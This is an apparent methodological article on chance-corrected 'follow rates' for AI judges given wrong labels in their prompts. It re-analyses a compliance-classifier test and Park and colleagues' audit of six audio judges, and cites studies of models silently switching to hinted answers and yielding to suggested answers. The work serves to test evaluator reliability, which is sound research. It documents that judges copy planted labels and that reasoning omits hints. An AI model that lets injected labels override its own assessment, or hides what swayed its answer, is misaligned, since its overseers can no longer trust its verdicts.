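Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on messaging campaigns illustrates the four chance levels with real verdicts. People had labelled 441 samples as "compliant", "drifting" or "shaft", the system's name for prohibited content. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. The judge, GPT-4.1, then labelled the samples twice at temperature 0, the setting that makes its answers most repeatable, once with no information about earlier verdicts and once with a block of metadata that contained a wrong label.

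Group B consists of the 219 samples that the classifier had labelled correctly. For each sample, the researchers drew one of the two wrong labels at random and kept it fixed. The judge gave that label on 25 samples (11.42%) without the metadata and on 41 (18.72%) with it. The rise is 7.31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.65 to 11.42, so the effect is small but probably real.

With b as the chance level, the corrected rate is 16/194, or about 0.08. If b is held fixed, the published interval for the rise gives a range of 0.04 to 0.13 for the corrected rate. Without the metadata, the judge made 52 errors in this group. Half of them, 26, would be expected to match the random draw, and 25 did, so the level e/(K − 1) gives almost the same result as b. Both count-based corrections give negative numbers, which the 2026 rule sets to zero, and would lead a tester to conclude that the judge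 ignores earlier verdicts.

Group A consists of the 222 samples that the classifier got wrong, and the metadata contained the classifier's wrong label. The judge gave that same label on 146 samples (65.77%) without seeing the metadata and on 181 (81.53%) with it. The corrected rate with b is 35/76, or 0.46.

| Chance level | c in Group B | Corrected rate in Group B | c in Group A | Corrected rate in Group A |
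|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/K | 0.33 | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 1/(K − 1) | 0.50 | −0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| e/(K − 1) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Measured b | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The counts are too high in Group B, which hides an effect, and too low in Group A, which exaggerates one. In Group A, even e/(K − 1) is far too low, because 146 of the judge's 174 unaided errors matched the classifier's. The same samples may mislead both models, or some of the human labels may be debatable. Either way, the wrong labels weren't drawn at random, so the judge's error rate isn't enough to predict how often the two models will make the same error.

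A correction for chance should return about 0 for a judge that has seen no label. For GPT-4.1's answers without the metadata, the 1/(K − 1) version returns 0.32 in Group A and −0.77 in Group B, before negative values are set to zero. Pooling the two groups does not solve the problem, since the same version returns −0.22 over all 441 samples. With the metadata, the pooled follow rate is 0.503. The 1/(K − 1) version corrects this to 0.01, while the measured baseline gives 0.19.

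The paper gives no intervals for Group A. A rough calculation that treats the two runs as separate samples gives an interval of 0.25 to 0.61 for the corrected rate of 0.46. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the judge saw the same samples both times.

The runs differed in more than the label, because the metadata also described the sample as a revision and gave an attempt number, and either might affect a judge. In Group A, the researchers tried the revision wording alone. The judge again gave the classifier's label on 65.77% of samples, and its accuracy was 22.97% instead of 21.62%, so the wording had little effect. Using this run as the baseline leaves the corrected rate at 0.46. This run doesn't rule out an effect of the attempt number or the layout, and Group B had no such run. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore attribute their results to the whole block, not to the label.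 A better baseline would keep the block and leave out only the label.

### Changes in both directions

In Group B, 17 of the 167 samples that the judge labelled correctly unaided changed to the assigned wrong label, a flip rate of 10.18% (interval 5.88% to 15.06%). The researchers also tried two additions to the prompt, each with and without the metadata. When the judge had to reason step by step, 20 of 149 correct answers flipped (13.42%). With a warning to disregard earlier scores and other metadata, 7 of 163 flipped (4.29%, interval 1.31% to 7.64%).

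With the warning, the figures other than the flip rate show almost no remaining effect. Accuracy was 74.43% with and without the metadata, and repeats of the assigned label rose by only 0.91 points, or two samples, with an interval from −2.28 to 4.11. If seven correct answers changed to that label and the total rose by two, at least five samples must have changed from it to another answer. The flip rate counts only answers that change to the label and can't be negative, so an interval above zero does not show that the label had an effect. The corrected rate also accounts for answers that change away from it. The paper doesn't report b for the prompt with the warning, but b can't exceed the judge's error rate of 25.57%, so the corrected rate is about 0.01 whatever the value of b.

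The same limit is useful in Group A, where the warning cut the rise in repeats from 15.77 to 7.66 points. The judge was wrong on 70.27% of these samples without the metadata, so the corrected rate is at most 0.26 with the warning, compared with 0.46 without it. These are point estimates from one judge on one task, and the warning did not reduce the influence of earlier scores on a numerical grading task.

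### Estimating random changes from the other options

Studies of hints in multiple-choice questions often use another correction. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. Models sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance, and then their written reasoning need not mention the hint. Counting these cases would underestimate how often models mention hints that did change their answers.

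To estimate their number, the paper uses changes that the hint does not explain. Let p be the share of questions on which the model moves to the hinted answer from another one, and q the share on which it moves between two answers that were not hinted at. With n options, a model that abandons its original answer can go to the hinted option or to one of n − 2 others. If random changes are equally likely to land on each of these, a share q/(n − 2) of questions should end up on the hinted option by chance. The fraction of moves to the hint that the hint caused is then

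α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p)

and the researchers divide the raw rate of mentions by α.

Suppose a model answers 200 four-option questions, and none of its answers without the hint matches the hinted answer. With the hint, it moves to the hinted answer on 50 questions and to another new answer on 12. Those 12 moves are spread over two options per question, so an estimated 12/2 = 6 of the moves to the hinted answer are random, and α is 44/50, or 0.88. If the model mentions the hint in 22 of the 50 cases, the raw rate is 0.44 and the corrected rate is 0.44/0.88 = 0.50.

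The same reasoning can correct a follow rate. In the example of 100 clips, the judge gave something other than the assigned wrong label on 85 clips unaided. Of these, 27 moved to that label when the prompt contained it. Another 4 moved between correct and some other wrong label, assuming that the 8 clips with another wrong label in both runs kept the same one. Subtracting half of those 4 from the 27 leaves 25 moves out of 85, or 0.29. The measured baseline gives the same figure because it subtracts the 2 clips that moved away from the assigned label. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two estimates should be close when changes are random and evenly spread, because the judge should then move away from a label about as often as it moves to it.

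An advantage of this method is that q comes from the run with the hint. If a longer prompt makes the judge's answers less consistent, q and the correction both increase, whereas a baseline measured with a shorter prompt would miss the effect. The method's weakness is that it assumes random changes spread evenly across labels. If a judge's answers vary mostly between fear and sadness, and the supplied label is one of them, the method underestimates the random moves to that label. The same problem arises when the hint is correct and the model's first answer was wrong, since a second attempt may well produce the right answer without the hint. The hint can also change q directly, for instance by causing the judge to reconsider and choose a third answer.

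This method doesn't work with two options. A judge that changes its answer from "retain" can only choose "revise", so if "revise" is the supplied label, there is no third answer to show how often the judge changes at random. Both q and n − 2 are zero, so their ratio is undefined. The 1/(K − 1) correction fails differently, by setting the chance level at 100% for two labels. A tester with two labels can instead repeat the run without supplying a label and count how often the answers change.

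*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models changed their answers on about 1% to 5% of questions because of randomness or small differences in the prompt. The study's cues moved reasoning models to the cued answer about 10% to 30% of the time, so random changes could account for a sizeable part of the effect of the weakest cues.

Some tests choose their questions to avoid most chance matches with the wrong hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes an evaluation that adds wrong hints only to questions the model got right unaided, and uses open-ended questions, on which a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. A judge with a fixed list of labels can't be tested with open-ended questions. Adding hints only to items it labeled correctly unaided turns the follow rate into a flip rate, which still includes some random changes.

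### The label as a cause

With b as the chance level, the corrected rate also has a causal meaning. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three probabilities relating an event to an outcome it may have caused. The most relevant here is the probability of sufficiency. In medicine, it is the probability that a healthy person who was not exposed to a hazard would have fallen ill if exposed. For a judge, the exposure is the wrong label in the prompt, and the outcome is that the judge gives that label. The probability of sufficiency is then the share of items on which adding the label to the prompt would make the judge give it, out of those on which the judge would not otherwise have given it.

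No tester can observe both outcomes under identical conditions, so the quantity has to come from the two rates. Tian and Pearl show that it equals

(F − b) / (1 − b)

under two assumptions. The first, exogeneity, is that nothing influences both the exposure and the outcome. A tester satisfies it by sending the same items through both runs, as long as only the label differs. The second, monotonicity, is that the exposure never prevents the outcome. For a judge, this means that the supplied label never drives it away from an answer it would otherwise have given. According to the paper, epidemiologists call this formula the relative difference, and it also appears in psychology as a measure of causal power.

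The other two probabilities rely on the same assumptions. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is F − b, the share of all items on which the label causes the repeat. The probability of necessity is (F − b)/F, the share of repeats that would not have occurred without the label.

| Data | Share of all items changed, F − b | Share of repeats due to the label, (F − b)/F | Share captured among the rest, (F − b)/(1 − b) |
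|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clips | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Compliance, Group B | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Compliance, Group A | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The order of the two compliance groups depends on the question. The metadata did not cause most of the repeated errors in Group A, because the judge would have made about four in five of them anyway. But when the judge would have avoided the classifier's error, the metadata led it to repeat that error nearly half the time. The corrected follow rate measures only this second proportion.

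This reading also resolves a problem with the two-part model. For the judge that was sure of 60 clips and unsure of 40, the formula gave 22%, although the judge adopted the label on 30% of clips. The 22% is correct as a probability of sufficiency. The judge would not have given the label unaided on 85 clips, and the label changed its answer on about 19 of them. It would have made the same mistake without the label on the other clips where it adopted it.

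### When the label drives the judge away

Monotonicity can fail for good reasons. A judge told that a message has been revised might infer that its author has fixed the earlier problem, and so reject a verdict it would otherwise have reached. A warning that the classifier is unreliable could have the same effect. For example, a judge might give the assigned wrong label on 20 of 100 items without seeing it. If, when shown the label, the judge switches to it on 10 of the other 80 items and away from it on 10 of the 20, F and b are both 0.20 and the corrected rate is 0. Yet the label changed 20 verdicts, and the true probability of sufficiency is 10/80, or 0.125.

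Tian and Pearl also give bounds on the probability of sufficiency that hold without monotonicity. The lower bound is the corrected rate, or 0 if that rate is negative. The upper bound is min(F, 1 − b) / (1 − b). They derived the bounds with a computer program that solves the underlying optimization problem symbolically. Li and Pearl later proved them theoretically, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

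The bounds are 0.08 and 0.21 for Group B, and 0.46 and 1 for Group A. A value of 1 for Group A would require the metadata to drive the judge away from 41 of the 146 errors it had made unaided, while also capturing all the remaining samples. That is hard to believe, because the metadata repeats those same errors. The count-based results for Group A, 0.63 and 0.72, lie within the bounds, but this doesn't support them, because they come from the number of labels and not from evidence that the judge rejected any.

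The published counts show that monotonicity did not hold strictly in Group B. Repeats rose by 16, from 25 to 41, but 17 correct answers changed to the assigned label, so at least one sample must have changed from the assigned label to another. Under the warning, at least five samples did so. Ordinary instability could explain so few cases, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run even at temperature 0.

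A judge whose answers vary between runs has no single answer that it would have given without the label. Monotonicity can then mean that showing the judge a label never lowers its probability of giving that label on any item. The corrected rate is then the average increase in that probability divided by the average of the most it could have increased. Running each item several times, with and without the label, would help to show whether the judge is rejecting some labels or its answers are just varying at random. If it gives the label in nine of ten runs without seeing it but in only two of ten with the label in its prompt, chance is an unlikely explanation.

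## What does the corrected rate show when it is applied to real judges?

In July 2026, Park and colleagues published raw and corrected follow rates for six audio judges on two tasks, with the wrong label in four different positions, along with each judge's accuracy from the audio alone. A reader can therefore replace their chance level of 1/(K − 1) with e/(K − 1), where e is the judge's error rate from the audio alone. This makes little difference when the judges identify emotions, but it overturns one of their conclusions about languages.

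### Six judges and two tasks

Two of the judges are closed models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The other four have public weights: NVIDIA's Audio-Flamingo-3, Mistral's Voxtral-Small-24B, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The two Qwen3-Omni versions share a base model and differ only in the last stage of training.

The emotion task used 240 clips from RAVDESS, in which actors speak the same two neutral sentences with different emotions, so the words don't give away the answer. There were eight emotions (K is 8), with 30 clips each. The language task used up to 60 clips each of English, French, German and Japanese from FLEURS, so K is 4. Emotion was much harder. From the audio alone, the judges' accuracy on emotion ranged from 0.13, about chance level, to 0.68, while four of the six recognised the language at least 99% of the time.

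Each judge received the clips with the wrong label in each of the four positions and, in another run, with the correct label. On emotion, the correct label raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.96 for Gemini-3-Flash but only from 0.13 to 0.25 for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking. The other four judges also improved, so all six used the labels to some extent.

The table shows the raw follow rates on emotion, with the published corrected rates in brackets.

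| Judge | Accuracy from audio alone | Before the question | After the question | System instruction | Rubric hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.47 | 0.68 (0.63) | 0.63 (0.57) | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.58 (0.51) |
| GPT-Audio | 0.29 | 0.95 (0.94) | 0.45 (0.36) | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.99 (0.99) |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.77 (0.73) | 0.87 (0.85) | 0.64 (0.58) | 0.97 (0.96) |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.30 (0.18) | 0.49 (0.41) | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.50) |
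| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 (0.02) | 0.41 (0.31) | 0.27 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.21) |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.17 | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.04 (0.00) | 0.09 (0.00) |

GPT-Audio repeated the wrong emotion on 99% of clips when the label was in the rubric, but on only 45% when it came after the question. That 54-point difference is the largest for any judge, though even Voxtral's rates span 21 points. A tester who tried only one position could reach the wrong ranking, because GPT-Audio repeats the wrong label more often than any other judge when the label comes before the question, but ranks fourth when it comes after.

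The judges also differ in which position affects them most. The rubric hint affected GPT-Audio and both Qwen models more than the other positions did, but it affected Gemini-3-Flash least, and that model followed the system instruction most. Park and colleagues conclude that authoritative framing strengthens the effect, but their test can't separate framing from position because the wording changes when the label becomes a hint in a rubric. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of agents that judge other systems' work, suggests that both matter. A note that asserted a verdict influenced these judges far more than one that only asked them to check for it. A note in the system prompt or in a final user message had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the record.

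### Recalculating the language results

On the language task, Audio-Flamingo-3 has a published corrected rate of 0.39 when the label comes after the question, 0.01 when it is in the system instruction and 0.83 when it is in the rubric. All the other judges have corrected rates of 0.00 in every position, so Park and colleagues conclude that only Audio-Flamingo-3 exceeds chance on this task.

The raw rates make that conclusion doubtful. GPT-Audio got about 1% of clips wrong from the audio alone, or two or three out of 240. When the rubric named the wrong language, the model gave that language on 27% of clips, or about 65. The published correction turns the 27% rate into zero because it is below the correction's chance level of 1/3.

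The last column of this table was recalculated from the published accuracies using e/(K − 1) and is not a result from the paper. Negative values are left unchanged, and Voxtral is omitted because most of its outputs on this task were unreadable.

| Judge | Accuracy from audio alone | Position of the wrong label | Raw follow rate | Published corrected rate | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
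| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.00 | All four | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.99 | Before | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-Audio | 0.99 | Rubric | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 1.00 | After | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 1.00 | Rubric | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.36 | Before | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.36 | Rubric | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
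| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.99 | After | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.99 | System | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.99 | Rubric | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

For judges that are almost always right unaided, the corrected rate is very close to the raw rate and hardly depends on how they spread their errors across the wrong labels. For GPT-Audio, b is at most about 0.01 because it can't exceed e. Even if every unaided error matched the supplied label, GPT-Audio's corrected rate in the rubric position would be 0.26.

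The audio-only run isn't a perfect baseline, because even irrelevant text can affect a judge. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's accuracy on emotion fell from 41.8% to 27.8% when each clip came with an irrelevant description. But this kind of confusion probably doesn't explain GPT-Audio's language results. If the rubric hint had merely confused it, and its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong languages, it would have had to get 81% of clips wrong to match the wrong label on 27%. With the correct label in the prompt, it got every clip right.

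Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's results are harder to interpret. Its error rate of 0.64 gives a chance level of 0.21, which puts it below chance in three of the four positions. But that error rate may be too high. This judge was right on every clip when the prompt contained the correct language, and it repeated wrong languages on at most 33% of clips. A judge that couldn't recognise the languages could not have accepted all the correct labels while rejecting most of the wrong ones. Its audio-only run may have included unreadable outputs, which count as errors, or the prompt may have suited it badly. If its true error rate were close to zero, its corrected rates would range from 0.09 to 0.33, also above chance.

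### Recalculating the emotion results

On emotion, chance levels based on the number of labels and on error rates are similar because the judges make many mistakes, spread over seven wrong labels. Gemini-3-Flash is wrong on 53% of clips unaided, so e/(K − 1) is 0.53/7, or about 0.08, compared with 0.14 in the published correction. Replacing 0.14 with 0.08 raises its corrected rate from 0.63 to 0.65 when the label comes before the question.

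The recalculation matters most for Audio-Flamingo-3, the most accurate judge. Its rate rises from 0.02 to 0.12 before the question, from 0.31 to 0.38 after it, from 0.15 to 0.24 in the system instruction and from 0.21 to 0.30 in the rubric. No positive rate for any other judge rises by more than 0.04. The recalculation does not change the order of the six judges in any position.

These figures are less certain than the language figures because they depend on how each judge's errors are distributed across the emotions. If the fixed permutation paired emotions that Gemini-3-Flash often confuses, so that half its unaided errors matched the assigned label, its no-label rate would be about 0.27 and its corrected rate before the question would fall to 0.56. The judges' answers from the audio-only run would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the judges' accuracy.

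Most of the conclusions about emotion still hold after the correction. Five of the six judges have a corrected rate above 0.30 in at least one position, and the position still makes a large difference. Audio-Flamingo-3, described as resisting wrong emotion labels, does so only in comparison with the other judges. It repeats wrong labels less often than they do partly because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, which the published correction does not account for.

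On language, Audio-Flamingo-3 still follows wrong labels most often, and Gemini-3-Flash doesn't follow them at all. GPT-Audio also exceeds chance in all four positions, and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct clearly does in the rubric, which contradicts the claim that only Audio-Flamingo-3 does. Position also affects more judges than the published correction shows. That correction sets all of GPT-Audio's language rates to zero, which hides that the rubric more than doubled its follow rate.

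Park and colleagues also suggest that judges that already rely on the audio tend to resist such shortcuts. This doesn't fit well with the judges' accuracy against the reference labels. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and Voxtral were the least accurate on emotion, yet they followed wrong labels less than Gemini-3-Flash, the second most accurate, in every position. On language, Audio-Flamingo-3 recognised 99% of clips unaided but still gave the wrong language on 89% of them when it appeared in the rubric. It could evidently identify the language, so an inability to check the label can't explain these errors.

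### Outputs that contain no label

Voxtral's raw follow rates on language are low partly because most of its outputs were unreadable. The rates are 0.08 with the label before the question, 0.08 after it, 0.04 in the system instruction and 0.11 in the rubric, but the paper puts the share of readable outputs for this judge and task at 0.10. The researchers could not extract a language from the other 90%, and each of these outputs counts as not following the label.

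If 0.10 is the average share of readable answers over the four positions, about 78% of Voxtral's readable answers repeated the wrong language. Excluding the unreadable outputs would turn one of the lowest rates in the audit into one of the highest. The 78% isn't trustworthy either, because Voxtral may have produced a readable label mainly when it was copying one. Its true follow rate could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.98, depending on what the missing answers would have been. These data don't support the paper's statement that Voxtral stays at chance on language.

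The 0.10 can't be the share of readable outputs in each run, because Voxtral was correct on 20% of clips with the correct label, and an unreadable output can't be correct. Its rubric follow rate of 0.11 is also slightly above 0.10, though rounding could explain that. Reporting the readable share separately for each position would remove the doubt.

Unreadable outputs also make the recalculated chance level too high, because they count as errors without naming a wrong language. Voxtral's accuracy at identifying the language from the audio alone was 0.03, which gives an error rate of 0.97 and a chance level of 0.32. That chance level would be right only if nearly every output named a wrong language. If 90% of the outputs were unreadable, as in the reference test, at most 7% named a wrong language, and the chance level would be about 0.02.

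Voxtral's accuracy of 0.03 on language is far below the 0.25 or so that random guessing among four languages would give. Park and colleagues take it to mean that Voxtral can't infer language from audio, but it looks more like a failure to answer in the required form. Voxtral did produce language labels when the prompt contained a transcript, with an accuracy of 0.99. Its low follow rates on emotion are better evidence, because all its outputs on that task were readable.

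Other tests of audio models have the same difficulty. In *Machine Hearing* (2026), a benchmark of 13 sound-recognition tasks, GPT-Audio-Mini gave valid answers to fewer than 5% of items in one task, none in another and all in a third. One model that had to name a type of ship gave the invalid answer "Tank" instead of "Tanker". The benchmark counts invalid answers as wrong, so a low score can reflect either poor sound recognition or a small wording error.

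### A baseline that cannot be one

Another table in the paper seems to contain the no-label rate b, which a measured-baseline correction needs. It covers a final experiment on emotion, in which the researchers compared a wrong reference label with a wrong label from a classifier, and then supplied both together. The caption describes every cell as the rate of giving the wrong label, so the column headed "none", which shows the audio-only baseline, would be b.

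The column can't be the rate at which judges gave one particular wrong label. It lists 0.70 for Audio-Flamingo-3, which was correct on 68% of the same clips from the audio alone, and those two shares add up to more than 100%. For five of the six judges, the column is within 0.06 of the audio-only accuracy, so it probably contains accuracies from another run.

A reader who missed this would use 0.44 as the chance level for Gemini-3-Flash and get a corrected rate of 0.43 before the question, instead of 0.65. The same mistake would give Audio-Flamingo-3 a rate of −1.80, which would probably make the reader suspicious.

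Voxtral's rate for a wrong reference label also differs between tables. The other five judges' rates match those in the main emotion table with the label before the question, but Voxtral's is 0.41 in one table and 0.05 in the other. The paper doesn't mention this gap, and unreadable outputs can't explain it, because all of Voxtral's emotion outputs were readable in the reference test. Voxtral's figures are therefore best left out of the comparison between the two kinds of label.

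### Classifier labels and reference labels

The judge received the classifier's label in a text description of the clip, which the paper calls a blueprint. The blueprint also contained a transcript, details about the speaker, and phrases such as "mean pitch is high". When it included the classifier's real predictions, five judges reached an accuracy of 0.80 on emotion without hearing the clip. This matched the classifier's own accuracy, as it would if the judges had copied its labels.

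The researchers then gave the judges the audio and a wrong classifier label. The table compares how often the judges repeated that label with how often they repeated a wrong reference label, first in the position used for the comparison and then in the position that affected each judge most.

| Judge | Wrong classifier label | Wrong reference label before the question | Wrong reference label in its strongest position |
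|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Audio | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the classifier's label has more influence. On emotion, this is true for every judge, but for the first three the difference comes mostly from the position of the reference label. When the reference label is in its strongest position, the difference for those three shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.03, and only Qwen3-Omni-Thinking and Audio-Flamingo-3 still show a sizeable gap. The corrected rates support the same conclusion, because both kinds of label have the same chance level when the judge, the clips and the wrong labels are the same.

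Supplying both labels together raised Audio-Flamingo-3's follow rate from 0.52 to 0.68 and had little effect on the other judges' rates. Both labels named the same wrong emotion, so this condition can't show which one a judge would follow if they differed.

On language, Audio-Flamingo-3, GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct all followed the reference label more than the classifier's label. Given the audio and a wrong classifier label, Audio-Flamingo-3 was still correct on 97% of clips, so it repeated the wrong label on at most 3%. It repeated wrong reference labels on up to 89%. The claim that the classifier's label has the stronger influence therefore holds only for emotion.

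Park and colleagues explain the difference between the tasks by what the judges can hear: judges reject a wrong classifier label when they can recognise the language in the audio, and copy the label when they can't check it. But the blueprint contains a transcript, and a transcript in French identifies the language without audio. Five of the six judges had an accuracy of at least 0.96 from the transcript and speaker details alone. GPT-4o, which replaced GPT-Audio when there was no sound, was right on every clip even with the wrong classifier label in the prompt. The judges may therefore have rejected the label because of the transcript rather than the audio. Repeating the test with the transcript removed from the blueprint would separate the two explanations.

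The classifier results appear stable. When the researchers repeated the runs with more random sampling, no accuracy varied by more than 0.038. They don't report a similar check for the reference labels.

One result in this part of the audit is hard to believe. The researchers tested whether the classifier's authority matters by removing the words "a classifier says" and leaving the wrong label in the blueprint. Without any audio, accuracy on emotion rose from 0.00 to 0.55 for GPT-4o and from 0.00 to 0.63 for Voxtral. Nothing in the prompt, as the paper describes it, would reveal the correct emotion, and the same judges scored 0.13 when the blueprint held only the transcript and speaker details. Some other field may have leaked the answer, or the column may show something other than accuracy, so this result is not good evidence that mentioning a classifier makes judges copy its label.

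### No replication so far

No published study appears to replicate the audit or measure the same follow rate for later audio judges. The corrected rates therefore rest on one set of prompts and one permutation of the labels for each task.

The closest comparison is *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also includes Audio-Flamingo-3. It tested five models on 4,319 four-option audio questions and measured how often a misleading prompt changed a correct answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer after the model had responded, Audio-Flamingo-3 changed about 13% to 14% of its correct answers on two general audio test sets. When the instruction presupposed the wrong answer from the start, it changed 48% on one set and 73% on the other. This agrees with the audit's finding that whether a model accepts a wrong label can depend on where the label appears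 in the prompt. However, the benchmark's two conditions differ in more than position, because in the first the model could see its own earlier answer.

These percentages cover only questions that the model first got right, and they include changes to answers that nobody suggested, so they are not follow rates. Yao and colleagues don't correct them for chance, but for 18 combinations of model and test set they report the share of changed answers that matched the suggestion. That share exceeded 60% in 14 of the 18. Random changes spread evenly over three wrong options would match about 33% of the time, so the suggestion clearly had an effect. Asking "Are you sure?", with no suggested answer, made Audio-Flamingo-3 change 5% to 7% of its correct answers on the two general sets.

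They also found that models gave in to the user more often when the user's message was spoken. Three models tested on spoken arithmetic and moral questions changed an average of 18.5% of their correct answers after a written message and 41.5% after a spoken one. Park and colleagues supplied their labels in writing, so their rates may not apply to a judge that receives the wrong label as speech.

Earlier evidence is consistent with these results but can't be corrected for chance. Wang and colleagues gave seven older models text that contradicted each recording, after warning them that the text might be inaccurate. Average accuracy on emotion fell from about 38% to 2.3%. The study reports accuracy but not how often a model gave a particular wrong label, so the follow rate is unknown.

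Two later studies of speech judges address different questions. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether loudness, richer wording and emotional delivery affect ratings of speech quality, but they did not supply labels. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) supplies an emotion label in some prompts, but those prompts contain a transcript instead of the recording, so the judge hears nothing that could contradict the label.

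*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of text judges, comes closer to the control that the speech audit lacks. Its four judges checked the values that AI systems had passed to software tools. The researchers replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left every other word unchanged. On two of the three test sets, the rate at which the judges accepted wrong values rose by 20 to 58 percentage points. Both prompts contained a reference of the same form, so neither the extra text nor the request to consult a reference can explain the rise. An audio version could compare two wrong labels in the same way, and count how often the judge gives the first label when the prompt contains the second.

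## Can corrected rates be compared between tasks with different numbers of labels?

A tester can compare corrected rates between tasks only if the same influence gives the same score in each. If a, the share of wrong labels that a judge adopts in the two-part model, is 0.30 on a task with four labels and on another with eight, both corrected rates should be 0.30. With the no-label rate b as the chance level, measured separately on each task, they are, because 1 − F = (1 − a)(1 − b) for any number of labels. If the tester computes a chance level c from K instead, the corrected rate becomes

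1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − c)

This equals a only when b equals c. Otherwise, the score differs from a by an amount that depends on K, so tasks with the same influence but different K get different scores.

### The bottom of the scale

The problem is clearest for a judge that never gives the assigned wrong label unaided (b = 0). The table shows this judge's corrected rate if it ignores every wrong label and if it adopts 30% of them.

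| Number of labels, K | Adopts none, chance level 1/(K − 1) | Adopts 30%, chance level 1/(K − 1) | Adopts none, chance level 1/K | Adopts 30%, chance level 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| 8 | −0.17 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.26 |

A judge that never repeats the wrong label scores −1/(K − 2) with the 1/(K − 1) version and −1/(K − 1) with the 1/K version. Warrens gives −1/(K − 1) as the minimum of S, which is −1 with two categories and approaches 0 as categories are added. The maximum score is always 1, so the scale extends further below 0 when there are fewer labels. With the 1/(K − 1) version, a rise of 0.10 in F adds 0.20 to the score when there are three labels and 0.11 when there are twenty.

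The 2026 formula sets negative results to zero. The lowest score is therefore zero on every task, but it covers every F up to 0.50 with three labels, 0.33 with four and 0.14 with eight. A judge that makes no errors on its own and adopts a quarter of all wrong labels would score 0 on a four-label language task and 0.13 on an eight-label emotion task.

The lowest possible score under the measured-baseline correction also varies, but it is −b/(1 − b), so it depends on the judge's own mistakes rather than on K. This matters only if the label makes the judge less likely to give the labeled answer. In that case the tester can divide by b instead of 1 − b, which gives the share of unaided matches that disappeared, as a negative number. If b is 0.20 and F is 0.10, half of the matches disappeared and the score is −0.50, compared with −0.13 under the usual formula. Scores from this version always fall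 between −1 and 0, but they are unreliable when b is so small that there are few matches to lose.

### How many labels are real choices

K is the number of labels in the prompt, but a judge may never consider some of them. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six current models ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the blank freely 100 times, which showed the words it used most often. It then chose among four words, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that a number of invented participants had all picked the same one. Two of the four were fillers, which fitted the blank but gave the sentence a largely different meaning than the model's most frequent word did. The models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 trials, so although K was 4, each model was in practice choosing between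 two words.

How much the participants' choice of word influenced the models depended heavily on the word. With ten participants, the models' use of the chosen word rose by 49 percentage points when they had often produced it themselves. It rose by 30 points when the word was new but close in meaning to their favourite, by 24 when the meaning was only partly similar, and by 0 when it was very different. The 49-point figure comes from fewer questions than the others, but comparisons within the same model and sentence also showed a rise 14 to 19 points larger for a word the model had produced than for a new word close in meaning. The effect therefore ranged from 0 to 49 points without any change in K. The sentences had several acceptable completions, so the word the participants chose was less preferred rather than strictly wrong.

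Each shift is F − b, where b is that question's own baseline. Dividing by 1 − b would probably widen the differences, since the models presumably chose the more plausible words more often when answering alone.

For a wrong-label test, e/b is a simple estimate of how many wrong labels are real alternatives. It divides the judge's unaided errors by the errors that match the assigned label, and it equals K − 1 if errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels. In the example of 100 clips, it is 0.30/0.15 = 2, although there are three wrong labels. In the compliance test, which had two wrong labels, it is 52/25, or about 2.1, in Group B and 174/146, or about 1.2, in Group A. The judge and the label list were the same in both groups, so the effective number of labels depends on which wrong label the tester pairs with which item, not on the label list alone.

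Benchmarks with equal K differ in the same way. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models which wrong options language models choose and counts how many per question carry information about a model's ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of these informative wrong options.

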